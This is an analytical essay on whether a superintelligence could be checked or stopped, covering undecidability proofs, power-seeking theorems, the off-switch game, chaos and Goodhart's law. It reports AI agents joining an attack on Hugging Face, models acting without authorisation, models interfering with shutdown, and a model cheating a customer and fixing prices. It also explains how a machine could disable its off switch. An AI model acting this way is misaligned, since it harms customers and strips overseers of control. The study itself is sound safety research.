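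Automated trading has both of Perrow's properties. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, which Scott and Yampolskiy include in their catalogue of failures, trading programs helped push the Dow Jones share index down by about 9% in an episode that lasted 36 minutes. The remedies that followed did not prevent further flash crashes in 2015. A superintelligence that ran power grids, factories and hospitals together would be more complex than any stock exchange and could be at least as fast.

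The best-known reply to Perrow comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, which by Perrow's reasoning should have had frequent disasters but did not. A carrier launches and lands jets on a short, crowded, moving deck with a crew that is mostly young and constantly changing, yet serious accidents are rare.

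The researchers attributed this to habits that others could copy. Crews train constantly, and at least two people watch every critical step. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and even the most junior sailor can halt a landing. People who report their own mistakes are thanked instead of punished, so small errors are discovered before they can combine.

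The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how the United States handled its nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the optimists, but he found a long series of close calls, including some in which the safety arrangements had added to the danger, and concluded that Perrow's theory fitted better. His evidence also gives the optimists some support, since none of the close calls ended in an accidental nuclear explosion.

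OpenAI's failure in July 2026 only partly fits Perrow's definition of a normal accident. The way agents found one another through shared systems was complex enough, but the operators had six weeks' warning, which they would not have had in a tightly coupled system. A team with the habits of an aircraft carrier's crew would probably have stopped the tests in May. OpenAI has since adopted some of those habits. It now has clearer rules on who can stop a run, and for the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. AISI shut down all its runs within an hour of its alarm.

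Habits like these may not transfer fully to superintelligence, however. A carrier crew gets good at landing jets because it lands thousands of them, the jets behave much the same from month to month, and a mistake seldom destroys more than one aircraft. AI companies release a substantially different machine every few months. The first superintelligence would be more capable than any system on which its makers had learned their habits, though those weaker systems do supply plenty of near misses to learn from. The research on high reliability is therefore a good reason to expect fewer flaws from disciplined makers, but a much weaker reason to expect none on the first attempt.

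### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Perrow's theory is about how parts interact. A mathematical result answers the simpler argument that an imperfect maker must produce an unreliable product. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a designer can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts and using the majority output. The components that determine the majority can also be faulty, as long as every component's error rate stays below a certain threshold.

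Take three copies of a device that each fail 1% of the time, with a perfect vote-counter. The majority is wrong only if two or three of them fail at once. If *p* is the probability that one copy fails, and the copies fail independently, the probability of a wrong majority is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

The first term is the probability that exactly two copies fail, and the second is the probability that all three fail. With *p* = 0.01 the total is 0.000298, or about 0.03%, so the three-copy system is less than one-thirtieth as likely to fail as a single copy.

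Now suppose that the copies share a tenth of their faults. All three then fail together 0.1% of the time, and otherwise each fails independently 0.9% of the time. The majority is now wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before, and adding copies hardly helps:

| Copies | Failure rate with no shared faults | Failure rate with a tenth of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
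| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% |

However many copies there are, the rate cannot fall below 0.1%, because no vote can correct a mistake that every voter makes.

Copies of one AI model share far more than a tenth of their faults, because a trained model is a very long list of numbers and every copy has the same list. The copies may still give different answers to the same question, because there is usually some randomness in how a model produces its output. A vote can remove errors caused by that randomness, but it cannot remove a blind spot that came from training, because every copy has it. A wrong goal is the extreme case, since three copies with the goal of digging up iron pipes would all vote to do it.

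Copies that communicate can also lead one another astray. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% soon joined it, according to METR. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the others, but a majority vote would have overruled them.

Using models from different companies would help, but probably less than one might hope, because the companies train on overlapping text and use similar methods. Human programmers' mistakes overlap too, even when they work separately. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people tend to make mistakes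 on the same difficult parts of a problem.

Von Neumann's result therefore shows that imperfect makers do not have to produce unreliable machines. The same logic applies to the makers themselves. If three inspectors each miss one crack in ten and their oversights are independent, together they will miss only one in a thousand. But that independence is hard to get from copies of one mind or from inspectors who all trained at the same company.

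It also concerns a rate, and at 0.03% per decision, a machine that makes 1,000 decisions a day will get one wrong about every three days. Yampolskiy's rule is therefore close to true, but mainly because of the word "eventually", since almost anything that runs for long enough will fail at something.

### What has to survive testing

The premise can't rest on failures that a city can live with. It needs at least one serious flaw that gets through testing undetected.

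The chance that a serious flaw survives testing depends on how many there are and how good the tests are. Suppose a machine starts with 20 serious flaws and testing has an independent 99% chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If testing has a 99.9% chance of catching each flaw, that falls to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show that imperfect makers do not necessarily build flawed machines, although the risk can be substantial even when testing is very good.

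Rare behaviour is especially hard to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action in one of its 35 runs at AISI. If that is its true rate, a tester who stopped after 20 runs would have had a 56% chance of seeing no unauthorised action. When a machine passes *N* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Ten thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 0.03%, which would be excellent for a satnav but alarming for a machine that controls a country's power stations.

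Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble the machine's later work. Faulty instructions and faulty rewards often show up in tests because the machine does something visibly odd. A goal that matches the intended one only in training is harder to detect, because it produces the right behaviour until circumstances change. Brown and Young found their agents' hidden preferences by building 276 new situations, which is easy in a maze. No one can build a trial version of a world in which a superintelligence is already in charge. Unless its makers can rule out such goals by proof or by examining the machine's inner workings, they will see how it behaves in that position only once it is in charge.

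## Whether people could check or stop such a machine

The third premise of the argument from imperfect makers is that nobody could correct the machine's flaws. The makers would have two chances to do so. They could check the machine beforehand and not run it if it was dangerous, or they could stop it once it began to do harm.

Tests show only how a machine behaves while it is being tested. A stronger check would examine the program itself and establish what it would do in every situation. But mathematicians have known since 1936 that some checks of this kind are impossible.

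### A proof that no checker can judge every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that it is impossible to build a checker that takes any other program and its input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether running that program would harm people. This is true even if people have already worked out how to define harm and can write the definition in code.

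The proof relies on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Some programs finish, while others run forever. A program that counts up from 1 until it finds a number divisible by both 7 and 11 will halt at 77, but one that looks for an even number ending in 3 will never halt. Turing showed that no program can tell the two kinds apart in every case. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run forever if the checker predicted it would halt, and halt if the checker predicted it would run forever, so the checker would be wrong either way.

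Alfonseca and colleagues then showed that anyone with a harm checker could solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, called HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world and then does something that harms people, such as opening the floodgates of a dam.
3. HaltHarm reaches the floodgates only if T halts, so it is harmful if T halts and harmless if T runs forever.
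4. Give HaltHarm to the harm checker. If the answer is "harmful", T halts. If the answer is "harmless", T never halts.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm to get the answer. The harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved no program can do.

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that the same difficulty applies to harm and to every other property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can decide in every case whether another program will ever lie. Alfonseca and colleagues add that no general test could determine whether a program is superintelligent.

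To apply their proof to a superintelligence, they assume that it could run any program a computer can run and that its input could be as complex as the state of the world. Determining whether such a machine would ever do harm then includes determining what it would do if it ran HaltHarm.

### What the proof leaves open

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but point out that it applies to arbitrary programs. The makers of a superintelligence only need to judge the program they intend to run, and people can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones designed with a proof in mind.

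Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to show how hard it is to check what a program will do, but such checks sometimes succeed. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before halting. No program can identify busy beavers in general. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 tiny programs with five internal states seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case. But its members have also found six-state programs, each short enough to fit on a single line, whose behaviour depends on very hard unsolved problems in mathematics.

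Melo and colleagues suggest building AI systems from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always halts. In principle, its makers could then check its output for every possible input. But even a 40-character message, stored in 320 bits, has 2³²⁰ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

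Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to add a second program, the judge, which inspects each of the network's outputs and replaces any it rejects with one already known to be acceptable. If the judge rejects every pump setting above a safe pressure, no flaw in the network can cause the system to set a higher pressure. This only works if the network always produces an output, so they would force every system to stop after a limited number of steps.

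They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. An engineer can easily write a rule for pump pressure, but nobody knows how to write one for "this will not harm anyone". A judge that inspects one output at a time could also approve steps that are harmless individually but disastrous together.

The makers could also use a checker that can answer "don't know", and run only the machines it passes as safe. The impossibility proof doesn't rule out such a checker, since one that always answers "don't know" is never wrong. But that checker would pass no machines, so the makers would need one that passes at least some useful ones.

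Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could ever pass formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program behaves correctly. The method works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and a machine that dealt with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need to be far more general. Present experience supports their doubt. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof and its tools took some 20 person-years. A large AI model has hundreds of billions of learned numbers and no comparable specification. This is strong evidence that verifying a superintelligence would be hard, but it doesn't prove that it would be impossible.

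A superintelligence might also change after its makers had checked it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people could verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system that modifies itself, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Asking a second general AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because somebody would have to verify the supervisor too. This result also rules out only a method that works for every system. Makers could still forbid modifications, or allow only those that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or certainty. They might well be, but makers could choose to accept them.

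People routinely trust software that nobody has verified. Alfonseca and colleagues observe, for example, that no one has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt that the same trust would be justified for a machine that learns and adapts.

### Yampolskiy's wider claims

Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that every AI will eventually fail at its task, makes broader claims of impossibility. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he offers a short proof that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the machine. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

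Makers who want a safe machine don't need to predict every decision it will make, provided they can predict that none will be disastrous. An amateur who plays the world chess champion can't predict all the champion's moves, or he would play as well himself, but he can confidently predict that he will lose. Yampolskiy accepts that such general predictions are possible, noting that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which moves it would make but could predict that it would try to win.

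Yampolskiy's better argument is that a machine can reach almost any goal in many different ways, most of them undesirable. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test treatments. Someone might have correctly predicted that it would find a cure without foreseeing how.

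In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy concludes that the control problem as a whole is unsolvable. He considers only the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and accepts that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program. He also demands complete safety, because he thinks partial safety is meaningless when human survival is at stake. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year does add up to a 63% chance over 1,000 years. But no technology is completely safe, and people may be able to make a risk very small even if they can't eliminate it.

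Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. This is a fair warning to anyone who assumes a solution exists, but it is not evidence that there is none. He quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, who argues that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single safe design would refute it.

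### Why a machine might resist

If checking fails, people might still be able to switch the machine off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a second radio talk from 1951, in which Turing considered "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced machine would usually have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

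A machine whose only goal was to repair a city's leaks could repair none after the council switched it off, so it would have a reason to keep the council away from the switch. This would be true even if it neither feared death nor valued survival for its own sake. Russell makes the same point about a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more generally in 2012. Some intermediate goals help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is called instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) notes that, besides self-preservation, the usual candidates include resources, information, better reasoning and keeping one's final goals unchanged. The leak-repairing machine would repair more leaks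 if it had more crews and electricity, and fewer if the council changed its goal to painting hydrants.

### What the theorem on power-seeking proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states of the world by choosing actions. Its goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. An optimal agent chooses the actions that earn the most reward.

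In a simple example, such an agent must end up in one of four states: shut down, or in room A, B or C. It can reach any of them, can never leave the one it settles in, and seeks only to maximise its long-run average reward. The four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown and going to the room with the 4. Three quarters of the possible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, although none gives survival any special value. With 999 rooms, the proportion would be 99.9%.

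The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose one option leads to more possible end states than another. Swapping rewards turns every goal that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set, so at least as many goals favour the larger set. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player straight away, the game ends in one state, whereas survival leaves thousands of others within reach. For most ways of assigning rewards, an optimal player would avoid being caught immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

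Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by averaging the reward an optimal agent could earn across many goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2. An agent with a choice of two permanent states can expect 2/3, and one with a choice of three can expect 3/4. By this measure, keeping more options available gives an agent more power.

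The theorem applies to perfectly optimal agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They also construct a case in which the action that brings more power is a detour for most goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drops the requirement of perfect optimality and extends the result to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly, those that somebody can direct towards different outcomes by changing their goals.

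A more serious limitation is that "most goals" means most possible ways of distributing rewards, and designers don't choose among these at random. Most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses, but builders still build houses. Turner and colleagues recognise that designers will try to choose good goals, but they think it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking, and their theorem can't establish how hard.

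### The critics

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. They said humans evolved that urge, and a machine would have it only if somebody built it in. This is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious by nature, but it doesn't answer Omohundro's argument, in which a machine avoids shutdown only so that it can keep repairing leaks.

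In an online debate with Russell the same year, LeCun answered that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would not be stupid enough to give it a foolish goal without safeguards. This describes what makers intend more plausibly than what they do, since OpenAI left its monitoring software switched off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Makers could also try to train a machine not to seek power by penalising it whenever they see it doing so. But seeking power often produces results that earn rewards. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that such training could therefore reward a machine for seeking power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely.

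The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument moves too quickly from what would be useful to what a machine would do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

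Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, a machine might find power useful without being willing to do terrible things to get it. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

Thorstad also doubts that a capable machine would misunderstand its goal as badly as Russell's does. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible if it were superintelligent. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a machine would act. The models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested sometimes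 cheated even when told not to. The comparison with bank robbery also depends on Thorstad having decent values, which the makers would have to give the machine.

His objection weakens the premise about catastrophe more than the premise about correction. A machine with no desire to rule the world could still defeat its makers' attempts to correct it if its desire to keep running were strong enough to make it interfere with its off switch.

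Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, accepts that some goals are convergent but, as Tarsney reports, does not count power among them. Gallow argued in 2024 that even an agent with random desires would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and prefer choices that give it more choices later. The last of these is close to what Turner and colleagues call power, so the disagreement is partly about what "power" means.

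Tarsney examines how much of the original idea survives these criticisms. He models agents with randomly generated goals and finds that power is a convergent goal, but that this often doesn't help to predict behaviour. If a machine could take over either a bank or a shipping company, each would let it do things the other wouldn't, so nobody could predict its choice without knowing its goals. Prediction becomes easier when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would let the machine do almost anything the other options allow. The argument is therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of a superintelligence than that of weaker machines. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider case for catastrophe, because alignment may not be very hard.

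In tests since 2025, some language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. However, testers set up these situations deliberately, and some of the models may have been confused about which instruction took priority.

### The off-switch game

Omohundro's argument is about a machine that treats its goal as given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a machine whose goal is to do what a particular person wants, but which isn't sure what that is. The machine has a plan, and it can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch the machine off.

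Suppose that the machine is thinking of closing a main road to replace a water pipe. By its own estimate, there is a 60% chance that this is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits, and the person never makes a mistake, the person will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. Waiting is therefore worth

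0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the person has information that the machine lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a person who never errs is at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether its plan is good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

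0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 40%. The limit falls as the machine becomes more confident:

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for an unerring person | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
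| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

In this example, the machine will defer only to somebody who makes mistakes less often than it expects to make them itself. Sometimes that is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But a superintelligence might have similar grounds for ignoring an adult.

If the machine's confidence is justified, ignoring the switch will usually be good for the person. The danger is a machine that is 95% sure of what people want but mistaken. People would need the switch to correct that sort of flaw, and the machine's confidence would give it a reason to disable the switch.

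Makers could try to keep the machine uncertain about what people want, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed instead changing the machine's goal so that it has nothing to gain or lose from being switched off. Such a machine would have no reason to disable the switch or to protect it.

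The game also assumes that the person at the switch is the machine's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. Their calculations for people who make mistakes assume that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human errors follow one particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

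### The means to resist

A machine with a reason to resist shutdown would still need a way to do so. The off-switch game assumes that it can disable the switch. But a machine that runs in one building, with its only circuit breaker in a locked room that no computer can reach, may have no way to resist. It would have a much better chance if it had copies elsewhere, controlled the power grid or could persuade a guard not to open the door.

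How easily people could stop a superintelligence depends partly on what they have already given it. If they let it run much of the world, as the first premise assumes, they would give it many of the means it needed to resist them. To be able to switch off a machine that ran its pumps, a council would have to keep a breaker that only people could reach and engineers who could still work the pumps by hand. It would have to keep paying for both even in the years when the machine caused no trouble.

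## Whether a well-meaning superintelligence could lose control of the world

A machine put in charge of the world could share its makers' goals exactly and still fail if it cannot foresee what is coming, knows too little about the present, or cannot keep itself in working order.

### How far ahead any mind can see

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in the universe and every force acting on it. He wrote that nothing, past or future, would be uncertain to such a mind. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no real mind, however intelligent, could predict the future this well, because parts of the world are chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially into large errors in predicting the future.

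Their research group, AI Impacts, illustrates this with a simplified pinball table. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with 5 cm gaps between them. A ball bounces among them without friction, and the player wants to keep it there for as long as possible.

Imagine two balls that travel side by side towards the same disk, a tiny distance *d* apart. The disk is curved, so they hit it at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. If *R* is the radius of the disk, the surface turns by at least *d*/*R* between the two points of impact, and the bounce doubles that angle. By the time the balls have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

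2 × *L* × *d*/*R* = 2 × 5 × *d*/2 = 5*d*

Each bounce therefore multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five:

| Bounces | Uncertainty about the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 nanometres (the width of an atom) |
| 4 | about 60 nanometres |
| 8 | 0.04 millimetres |
| 12 | 2.4 centimetres |

After 12 bounces the uncertainty is larger than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball will hit the next one. No player could start with a much smaller uncertainty, because at the scale of atoms, fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after three or four bounces, and even a millionfold improvement in aim would add fewer than nine more.

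The standard real example is the weather. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of forecasting at about ten days, after which a detailed simulation does worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. A superintelligence might extend this limit slightly. It could also predict averages, such as how much rain usually falls in April, although in some chaotic systems even the averages shift unpredictably.

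Chaos matters only if it acts quickly enough to affect the machine's plans. The slow churning of rock inside the Earth may be chaotic, but AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that uncertainties about it would take 100,000 years or more to grow much, so they would hardly affect plans for the next century.

There is much less evidence of chaos in societies. AI Impacts thinks that markets are probably chaotic to some extent and that traffic can be, but such systems are hard to test. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, and where they do, even a perfect copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. Yet people are often predictable. City planners, for example, can be fairly sure that most commuters will travel to work tomorrow. Chaos is a good reason to doubt any plan that depends on what one person will say at a meeting next year,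 but it doesn't establish how far ahead a superintelligence could predict unemployment or the demand for water.

### Correcting as you go

The pinball calculation assumes that nobody touches the ball once it is moving. Good players avoid relying on luck among the disks. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flipper. AI Impacts describes this strategy and takes it as evidence that chaos limits how skilled a player can be. But the calculation limits only how long anyone can predict the ball among the disks, not how many points a player can score by keeping it away from them.

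A machine in charge of the table might also be able to change it. Suppose a camera measures the ball's position to within 0.01 millimetres after each bounce, and a magnet steers the ball back on course. The error grows to about 0.05 millimetres by the next disk, the magnet removes most of it, and the game can continue as long as the power stays on. Fusion researchers similarly use magnetic fields, adjusted thousands of times a second, to hold a turbulent gas in place at over 100 million degrees.

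The same applies to a machine that has to protect a coast from hurricanes. It needs strong sea walls and a few days' warning, but it doesn't need to know the date of a storm ten years from now.

Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, worked out how much long-range forecasts are worth to somebody who can change course. In their model, a decision-maker sets one quantity in each period, such as the amount a city spends on flood defences each year. The best amount, θ, changes over time. The decision-maker loses more the further its choice, *X*, is from θ, and also pays for changing its previous choice. The total loss for the year is

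½(*X* − θ)² + ½α(*X* − previous *X*)²

where α is the cost of adjustment. Because the change is squared, one big jump costs more than several small steps, which is a reason to look ahead. The decision-maker also receives new forecasts for every future year as time passes.

If α is 0, the decision-maker can ignore every year but the current one. If α is 3, which Millner and Heyen (2018) treat as fairly large in the working version of their paper, the penalty for change is so large that the decision-maker follows less than a tenth of the variation in θ. Even then, distant years matter little. If the decision-maker discounts the future by 5% a year, their formula gives each further year about 55% of the weight of the year before, so expected conditions ten years ahead count about 1/400 as much as this year's.

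This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a ruler must be able to foresee the future. But the model assumes that the decision-maker's choices don't affect θ, whereas people respond to whoever governs them. It also assumes that the decision-maker can reverse any mistake, at some loss. As AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) points out, a farmer choosing a crop at the start of the season gets only one chance. Managing the world would involve some choices like this, such as whether to release an engineered organism into the sea. A careful machine would avoid irreversible steps where it could, but waiting can also be irreversible. A month's delay at the start of an epidemic may let the disease spread too far to stop.

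### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Good corrections depend on knowing what is happening now. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among millions of people. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which steamers will sail half empty. Hayek thought prices let people use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and factories use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

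A superintelligence would have a large advantage over the planners of 1945 because it could read every ship's cargo records at once and calculate the best use of the empty space. That would overcome much of the difficulty Hayek described, but some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody has to choose. A woman may not know whether she would accept a longer commute for a bigger flat until she has seen both options and their prices, and no sensor could record her preference before then.

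The machine could avoid this by leaving such choices to her. Local decisions can also work well where prediction is poor, as Gershenson (2011) argues for traffic in *Facing Complexity*. He estimates that nobody can predict a car's position more than about two minutes ahead. Instead of timing traffic lights to fit a forecast of average flow, he had each light favour the street with more demand. Waiting times fell by more than 50%, even though the lights did not communicate directly.

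Hayek's argument is therefore strongest against a machine that makes every decision itself. A machine that used prices, local controllers and people's own choices would avoid much of the problem but have less direct control over the results.

### When a score replaces the goal

To improve something as vague as public health, a machine needs measures such as death rates and waiting times. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law, as people now usually put it, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

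In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents, a language model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is told that only its final bank balance counts. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, a customer asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a refund on an expired chocolate bar. The model agreed, then kept the money on the grounds that "every dollar matters".

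A healthy balance is usually a fair sign of a well-run business, because satisfied customers come back. But a refund reduces the balance immediately, while refusing one reduces it only by whatever the angry customer would have spent before the year ended. The customer's loss doesn't affect the balance. The harder a model works to raise the balance, the more it gains from finding such gaps between the balance and good business. In a version with competitors, Opus 4.6 also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival.

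A well-meaning superintelligence would pay the refund, because it would care about the customer as well as the score. But it would still depend on measures that other people could distort. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, some patients waited in ambulances outside, because the clock didn't start until they came in.

Even unbiased measurements would cause trouble. Suppose the machine compares 1,000 health policies, and the errors in its estimates are as large as the real differences between the policies. The policy with the highest estimate is probably good, but its estimate probably also contains an error in its favour. If both the errors and the real differences follow bell curves, that policy will on average deliver only half its estimated advantage over the average policy. A clever machine would expect this and halve the estimated advantage.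 But without better measurements it still couldn't tell which policy was best, and on average it would gain only about 70% of what that policy would have given.

### Side effects of the machine's own parts

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety organiser Remmelt Ellen think that good intentions would not help for long. They argue that any general AI able to maintain itself would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever its goals were. In outline, they reason as follows:

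1. Parts wear out, so a machine that lasts must keep replacing them. To do that, it must run mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
2. Every part has side effects on its surroundings. Tracking the effects of one part takes many others, which have side effects of their own, so no machine can track them all.
3. Some of the untracked effects will happen to help the parts that cause them to survive or multiply. Those parts will become more common, just as useful traits spread through natural selection.
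4. Hardware can work in conditions that would kill people. It doesn't need oxygen, for example. The untracked effects will therefore gradually change the planet to suit hardware until nobody can live there.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. The argument doesn't require any part of the machine to want power or anything else.

The second step is true, but control rarely depends on tracking every effect. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking individual air molecules. A machine that cared about people could monitor the air, the water and people's health directly, and investigate if any of them got worse. Ellen replies that temperature and pressure are easy to measure, but people depend on countless other conditions. That is a fair warning, since some harms take a long time to recognise. Governments took decades to ban leaded petrol, but they did discover the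 harm and act on it, and a superintelligence would presumably be quicker.

The third step requires parts to pass changes on to their copies, but engineers can make copying extremely accurate. With a standard 256-bit checksum, the chance that a random copying error goes unnoticed is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Ellen objects that such checks work only at one level, because a perfect copy of a badly designed part is still badly designed. He is right, but an inherited flaw will spread only if it also escapes the machine's other defences.

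The human body faces a similar problem. It has tens of trillions of cells, and any of them might multiply at the expense of the rest. The body usually prevents this for decades, although many people eventually get cancer. Its defences evolved by trial and error, while a superintelligence could redesign its own. Landry and Ellen have a good argument that maintenance would never end, but they haven't shown that it must fail.

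### Who repairs the repairer

In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, the maintenance does fail. Many people help run the Machine, but each knows only a small part of it, and "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". The first faults are minor. Odd noises spoil the music, the bathwater starts to smell, and beds fail to appear when called. People complain to a committee, which eventually admits that the mending apparatus needs mending. People get used to each new fault until the whole system stops.

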